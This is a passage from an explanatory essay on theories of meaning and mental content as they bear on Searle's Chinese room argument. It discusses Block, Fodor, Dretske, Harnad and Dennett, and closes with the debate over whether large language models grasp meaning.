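Block (1997) describes a theory in which narrow meaning comes from "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin, and wide meaning comes from something else, such as causal links to things. The philosopher Gilbert Harman instead proposed a single "long-arm" role that extends into the world.

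A program could guarantee at most a short-arm role. So on this theory, Axiom 3 is false if narrow meaning counts as semantics and true if only wide meaning does. Melnyk's example of thinking about Vienna concerns wide meaning, since a computer on the distant planet could run the same program and be thinking about Vienna's double. Block says that narrow meaning determines what a word refers to in each setting. A program might therefore guarantee a state that would be about Vienna on Earth and about its double on the distant planet. Narrow meaning is a kind of content, but it only gives a rule for getting from a setting to a city, and that rule isn't about any city. A computationalist who defends only narrow meaning has given up much of the strong AI thesis.

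Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what connects the two aspects. If they are independent, there could be a sentence with the inner role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in the theory rules this out, and that anyone who accepts both inner roles and truth conditions faces the same question. This is a fair reply to Fodor and LePore, but it doesn't answer the chess argument, because Searle also asks why the symbols in the room should be about one subject and not another.

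### If every link counts

In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block defines *holism* as the doctrine that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole theory or group of theories. He contrasts it with *molecularism*, the view that a small part of the theory is enough to determine the content. For example, a molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch", whatever else a person believes about chasing.

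Conceptual role semantics seems to lead to holism, which seems to imply that no two people mean the same thing by a word. Suppose Ann believes kiwis are nocturnal and Ben believes they are not. If every inferential link contributes to a word's meaning, "kiwi" has a different meaning for each of them. Ben then isn't contradicting Ann when he says, "Kiwis aren't nocturnal," because he isn't talking about what she calls kiwis. Ann would also change the meaning of her own word whenever she learned something new about the birds.

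Fodor and LePore add that holism makes it hard to explain how people understand new sentences. Someone might infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", but not from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake" alone. If that inference is part of what "rattling snake" means, the phrase doesn't get its meaning from its words in any simple way.

One of Block's replies is that perhaps only some inferences fix a word's meaning, such as those that explain the rest of its use. It is hard to say which ones. Quine argued that there is no scientifically respectable way to pick out the obvious candidates, the inferences that hold just because of what the words mean. Another reply is that people may not need to mean exactly the same thing. If Ann and Ben have thousands of links in common, their meanings may be similar enough for them to disagree about kiwis.

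The second reply seems right about ordinary conversation. In any case, holism is a weaker objection than it first appears to the claim that programs can give symbols meaning. It implies that a machine with different beliefs from ours would mean something different by its words, not that it would mean nothing. Schank's program, which has only a few links about restaurants, would mean something by "hamburger", though something very different from what a customer means. A program would have to copy a particular customer's whole web of beliefs to guarantee that it had exactly her thought.

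### Meaning as a link to the world

On the rival view, a state means whatever causes it in the right way, or whatever it carries information about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this view to Dennis Stampe, Dretske, Putnam, Fodor and Ruth Millikan, among others. Roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses some state to represent the presence of kiwis and real kiwis cause that state in an appropriate way. The system could be a brain, a computer or an arrangement of water pipes.

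In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) say that on this kind of theory, content consists of "nothing more than causal or nomic relationships" ("nomic" means lawlike). Fodor combined it with the view that thinking is computation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that people think by computing with mental representations structured much like sentences. On this combined view, computation explains how one thought leads to another, and links to the world explain what the thoughts are about.

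Saying which links count as "appropriate" is a serious problem. Suppose a tourist sees a weka, another brown flightless bird, and thinks "kiwi". If the state means whatever causes it, it means "kiwi or weka", and the tourist hasn't made a mistake. Fodor's solution was that wekas cause the state only because kiwis do. If kiwis stopped causing it, wekas would stop too, but kiwis would go on causing it even if the tourist learned to recognise wekas. Dretske instead held that a state's content is what learning or natural selection has given it the job of indicating, so a state with the job of indicating kiwis is wrong when a weka causes it.

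Theories about roles have the same problem. Block cites an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. He may have added wrongly, or he may use "+" for a different operation that matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers, in which case his answer is correct. Some philosophers think that all his dispositions could be the same either way. No solution is generally accepted, so neither kind of theory can yet claim to explain how symbols get their content.

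Dretske's appeal to history suggests how a machine's own states could determine what counts as a mistake, which Boden's "toehold in semantics" did not. A machine that learned from its errors would have the right kind of history. But Dretske thought that most machines lack such a history, and he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding by using them. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. Dretske's theory implies that this "Swampman" has no beliefs, because it lacks the right kind of history.

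This is hard to believe of a creature that talks and behaves exactly like a human, and many people will think it counts against the theory. But it also shows why the theory is compatible with Axiom 3. Two machines could run the same program even if only one had the right history, so the program alone wouldn't guarantee content.

Axiom 1 is no obstacle either. Georges Rey points out that the symbols a program operates on usually have a semantics, and that "it's just that the semantics is not involved in the specification". A postal worker can sort letters by postcode without reading them, but the letters still have meaning. Rey's own candidate for a mind is more elaborate than the Chinese room. It perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals, and translates sentences to and from its own internal representations. He thinks that explaining its behaviour would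 require the same descriptions we use for a Chinese speaker.

### A computer with a camera

Fodor made this argument in his 1980 commentary on Searle, *Searle on what only brains can do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a brain is not by itself enough to have the brain's beliefs, but thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. He admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones, and was sure only that a connection through a little man inside a robot's head was not one of them. He accused Searle of inferring from this one bad case that no connection would work.

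Searle replied that a camera's signals, printed as 0s and 1s on a paper tape, would only give the man in the room more symbols to handle. In his published answer to Fodor, Searle imagined that egg foo yung, a kind of omelette, actually causes the symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room. The man still doesn't know what the symbol means. Searle then presented a dilemma:

- If the causal link is just a fact about the symbol and the omelette, it doesn't give the symbol any meaning for the man.
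- If the link does make him understand the symbol, this is because it has produced a further mental state in him, and that state's content is what needs explaining.

The first half assumes that a symbol can mean something only if the man knows about its link to the world. A causal theorist denies this, since people can think about dogs without knowing which of their neurons respond to dogs. The man is also the wrong person to ask, because the answers in Chinese are not his, as Cole pointed out.

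The second half of the dilemma assumes that the causal link produces content, but a causal link can also be part of what makes something the kind of thing it is. A patch of red skin is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical patch caused by a hot lamp is not a sunburn. Similarly, a causal theorist can say that being caused by omelettes is part of what makes a state about omelettes. This reply avoids the dilemma but doesn't show that the causal theory is true.

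Searle had a deeper disagreement with these theories. He believed that outside causes determine whether a person really sees a tree or only hallucinates one, but that the experience has the same content either way. A brain in a vat could therefore have his thoughts. Putnam disagreed, arguing in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat, receiving signals from a computer, might use the words "brain" and "vat", but they wouldn't refer to brains or vats because it had never had contact with either. If Putnam is right, content depends partly on contact with the world, which neither a program nor a brain's biochemistry can supply.

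Searle is right that the robot reply gives up strong AI, and Fodor conceded this at the start of his commentary. But Fodor remained a computationalist, since he still thought that thinking consists of operations on symbols. Axiom 3 doesn't refute computationalism without strong AI. Searle's only support for the stronger claim he needs is the story of the man in the robot, where he assumes that the man would have to be the one who understands.

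### Grounding symbols in the senses

Harnad agrees with Searle about programs but thinks that sensors could make an important difference. He called the difficulty with closed systems of symbols, such as a dictionary without pictures, the *symbol grounding problem*. His solution, which he proposed in 1990, has three stages:

1. A system keeps copies of what reaches its senses, which allow it to judge how alike two things look.
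2. It learns which features distinguish one category from others, so that it can pick out horses, for example.
3. It gives these categories names and combines the names into descriptions. If it can already recognise horses and stripes, it can learn from the words "a horse with stripes" what a zebra is, and recognise the first one it sees.

Most words could then get their meaning from other words, as Rapaport thinks, provided some words depend on an ability to sort real things. This ability requires more than the stored image in Rapaport's network, because a system with it would also respond correctly to a horse it had never seen.

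Harnad also thinks that sensors block the Chinese room argument. A computer can work out whether a room is too cold, but it can't replace the thermometer or the furnace. Similarly, Searle can do all of a computer's symbol manipulation by hand, but he can't do a camera's work that way. When he reads digits from a tape, the camera has already done its part elsewhere. So if the camera is part of what understands, Searle isn't carrying out the whole process, and we can't infer from his lack of understanding that the whole process lacks it too.

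This is a good reply to Searle's version of the robot, but it doesn't explain why a camera should matter so much. If someone played the man a recording of an earlier tape, his calculations would be exactly the same. Harnad can answer that a recording doesn't change when somebody moves the horse, so it doesn't give the system an ability to sort anything. But that only explains what the ability is, not whether a machine with it would understand the word "horse" or just use it correctly. Harnad himself came to think that the ability might not be enough. In 2012, he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

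### Does anything have content of its own?

Axiom 2 seems the safest of the axioms, since almost everyone agrees that people have beliefs about things. Dennett agrees, but he thinks all intentionality, including our own, is derived, because attributing beliefs is only a way of predicting behaviour.

Dennett's reply to Searle therefore depends on what "contents" means. If Axioms 2 and 3 are about intrinsic content, he rejects Axiom 2. If they are about content that helps people make predictions, he accepts Axiom 2 but has a reason to reject Axiom 3, since a program that determined a machine's behavior would also largely determine how well such predictions worked.

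In 1987, Dennett illustrated his view with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its designers take one of its internal states to mean "quarter". The machine is then moved to Panama, where its new owners use it to accept the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. Now the state means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett denies that there is any further fact about what the state *really* means. He thinks the same is true of frogs and people, with natural selection in place of the machine's owners.

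Searle's reply to views like this is that derived content always depends on someone with intrinsic content. People say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold because they designed it for their own purposes, and they have real beliefs and desires. If every interpreter's thoughts got their content only from another interpreter, nothing would ever have any content. This is a strong objection to the claim that all content comes from interpreters, but it is weaker against theories that trace content to natural selection, which doesn't interpret anything.

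But if human thoughts get their content from natural selection, they have it whether or not anyone attributes it to them, and it is unclear why Dennett should call it derived. Dretske appeals to the same kind of history to explain how content can be *genuine*. The remaining dispute is whether thoughts have definite contents. Dennett thinks a state's evolutionary history often doesn't determine exactly what it means. Searle finds it incredible that this could be true of his own thoughts, and most people probably agree.

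Block's 1986 article draws the distinction without taking sides. A reader has to translate words on a page into thoughts, but doesn't have to translate the thoughts into anything else. Block calls the meaning of thoughts *autonomous* and the meaning of words on a page *inherited*. By this test, a computer's innermost states could also have autonomous meaning, if they have meaning at all. Block notes that on Searle's view, we can say only that autonomous meaning comes from the causal powers of brains or from equivalent ones. This explains where content comes from in our case, but not what it is or why a brain state is about one thing rather than another.

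| Position | What gives a state its content | Axiom denied | Could a computer have content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's causal powers, or equivalent ones | None | Yes, but not just by running a program |
| Rapaport | Links among internal states | Axiom 3 | Yes, with the right program |
| Block's two aspects | Inner role for narrow meaning, links to things for wide meaning | Axiom 3, for narrow meaning only | Narrow meaning from its program, wide meaning only with links |
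| Fodor in 1980, Dretske, Rey | Causes, information or history | None | Yes, with the right links or history |
| Harnad | The ability to sort things by means of the senses | None | Only with sensors, and feeling might still be missing |
| Dennett | How well we can predict the system by attributing beliefs to it | Axiom 2, if content has to be intrinsic | Yes, in the same sense as a person |

### Language models

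Large language models have revived this dispute, because many of them learned to use words almost entirely from text. The models' own answers don't help settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered "Yes" when asked whether it understood English words, but also agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training text includes arguments on both sides, so neither answer is good evidence about whether it understands.

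The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and takes the place of one of the speakers. It can make convincing small talk, but when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

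The octopus resembles the man in the Chinese room, but it illustrates a different claim. Axiom 3 is about what running a program guarantees, whereas Bender and Koller's claim is about what someone can learn from text. A program could have meaningful states even if nobody could have produced it by training on text. And a text might contain enough clues for a good codebreaker, as McCarthy thought, even if no program guarantees a mind. The story's prediction about behaviour also looks wrong now, since current language models give sensible answers to many practical questions about situations that nobody has described to them before. Bender and Koller's point about meaning can still be right, but only if it doesn't depend on the octopus's replies revealing that it doesn't understand.

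In reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended the conceptual-role view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that large language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept's meaning depends largely on how it relates to other concepts. People know what many words mean without having encountered the things they stand for, and some words stand for nothing that exists. They conclude that one can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or design, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to each other.

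McCoy and colleagues found that a symbolic structure can largely replace the process that produces a model's internal vectors, which is evidence that the relations among these vectors are rich and orderly. The finding doesn't show that they are relations among *meanings*, because changing which vector stands for what would leave all the relations intact. Piantadosi and Hill's position also conflicts with Axiom 3. If internal relations are enough for meaning, a man who worked through the same model with pencil and paper would produce the same meanings, whether or not he knew it.

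Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took the other side in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which adapts Harnad's problem to networks that compute with vectors. They distinguish several things that researchers have called "grounding", and think the important one is the link between a representation and what it refers to. On their account, which resembles Dretske's, a model's state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the model's training favoured it for doing so. They argue that some language models meet this condition, especially those tuned using people's judgements of their answers, since these judgements depend partly on whether the answers are true. They also argue that giving a model pictures or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this link.

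A language model's indirect link to the world through text has a parallel in human language. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" have only read or heard about him, but a chain of speakers and writers connects them to the man. Similarly, sentences about kiwis exist partly because people saw kiwis. A sceptic can reply that readers already understood a language and had experience of other people when they first came across Aristotle's name, whereas a language model starts with nothing but text.

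Even if Mollo and Millière are right, language models are not a counterexample to Axiom 3. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model. The two models would run the same program and give the same answers, but the random one would have no training history. On Mollo and Millière's account, its states would refer to nothing, like those of Dretske's Swampman.
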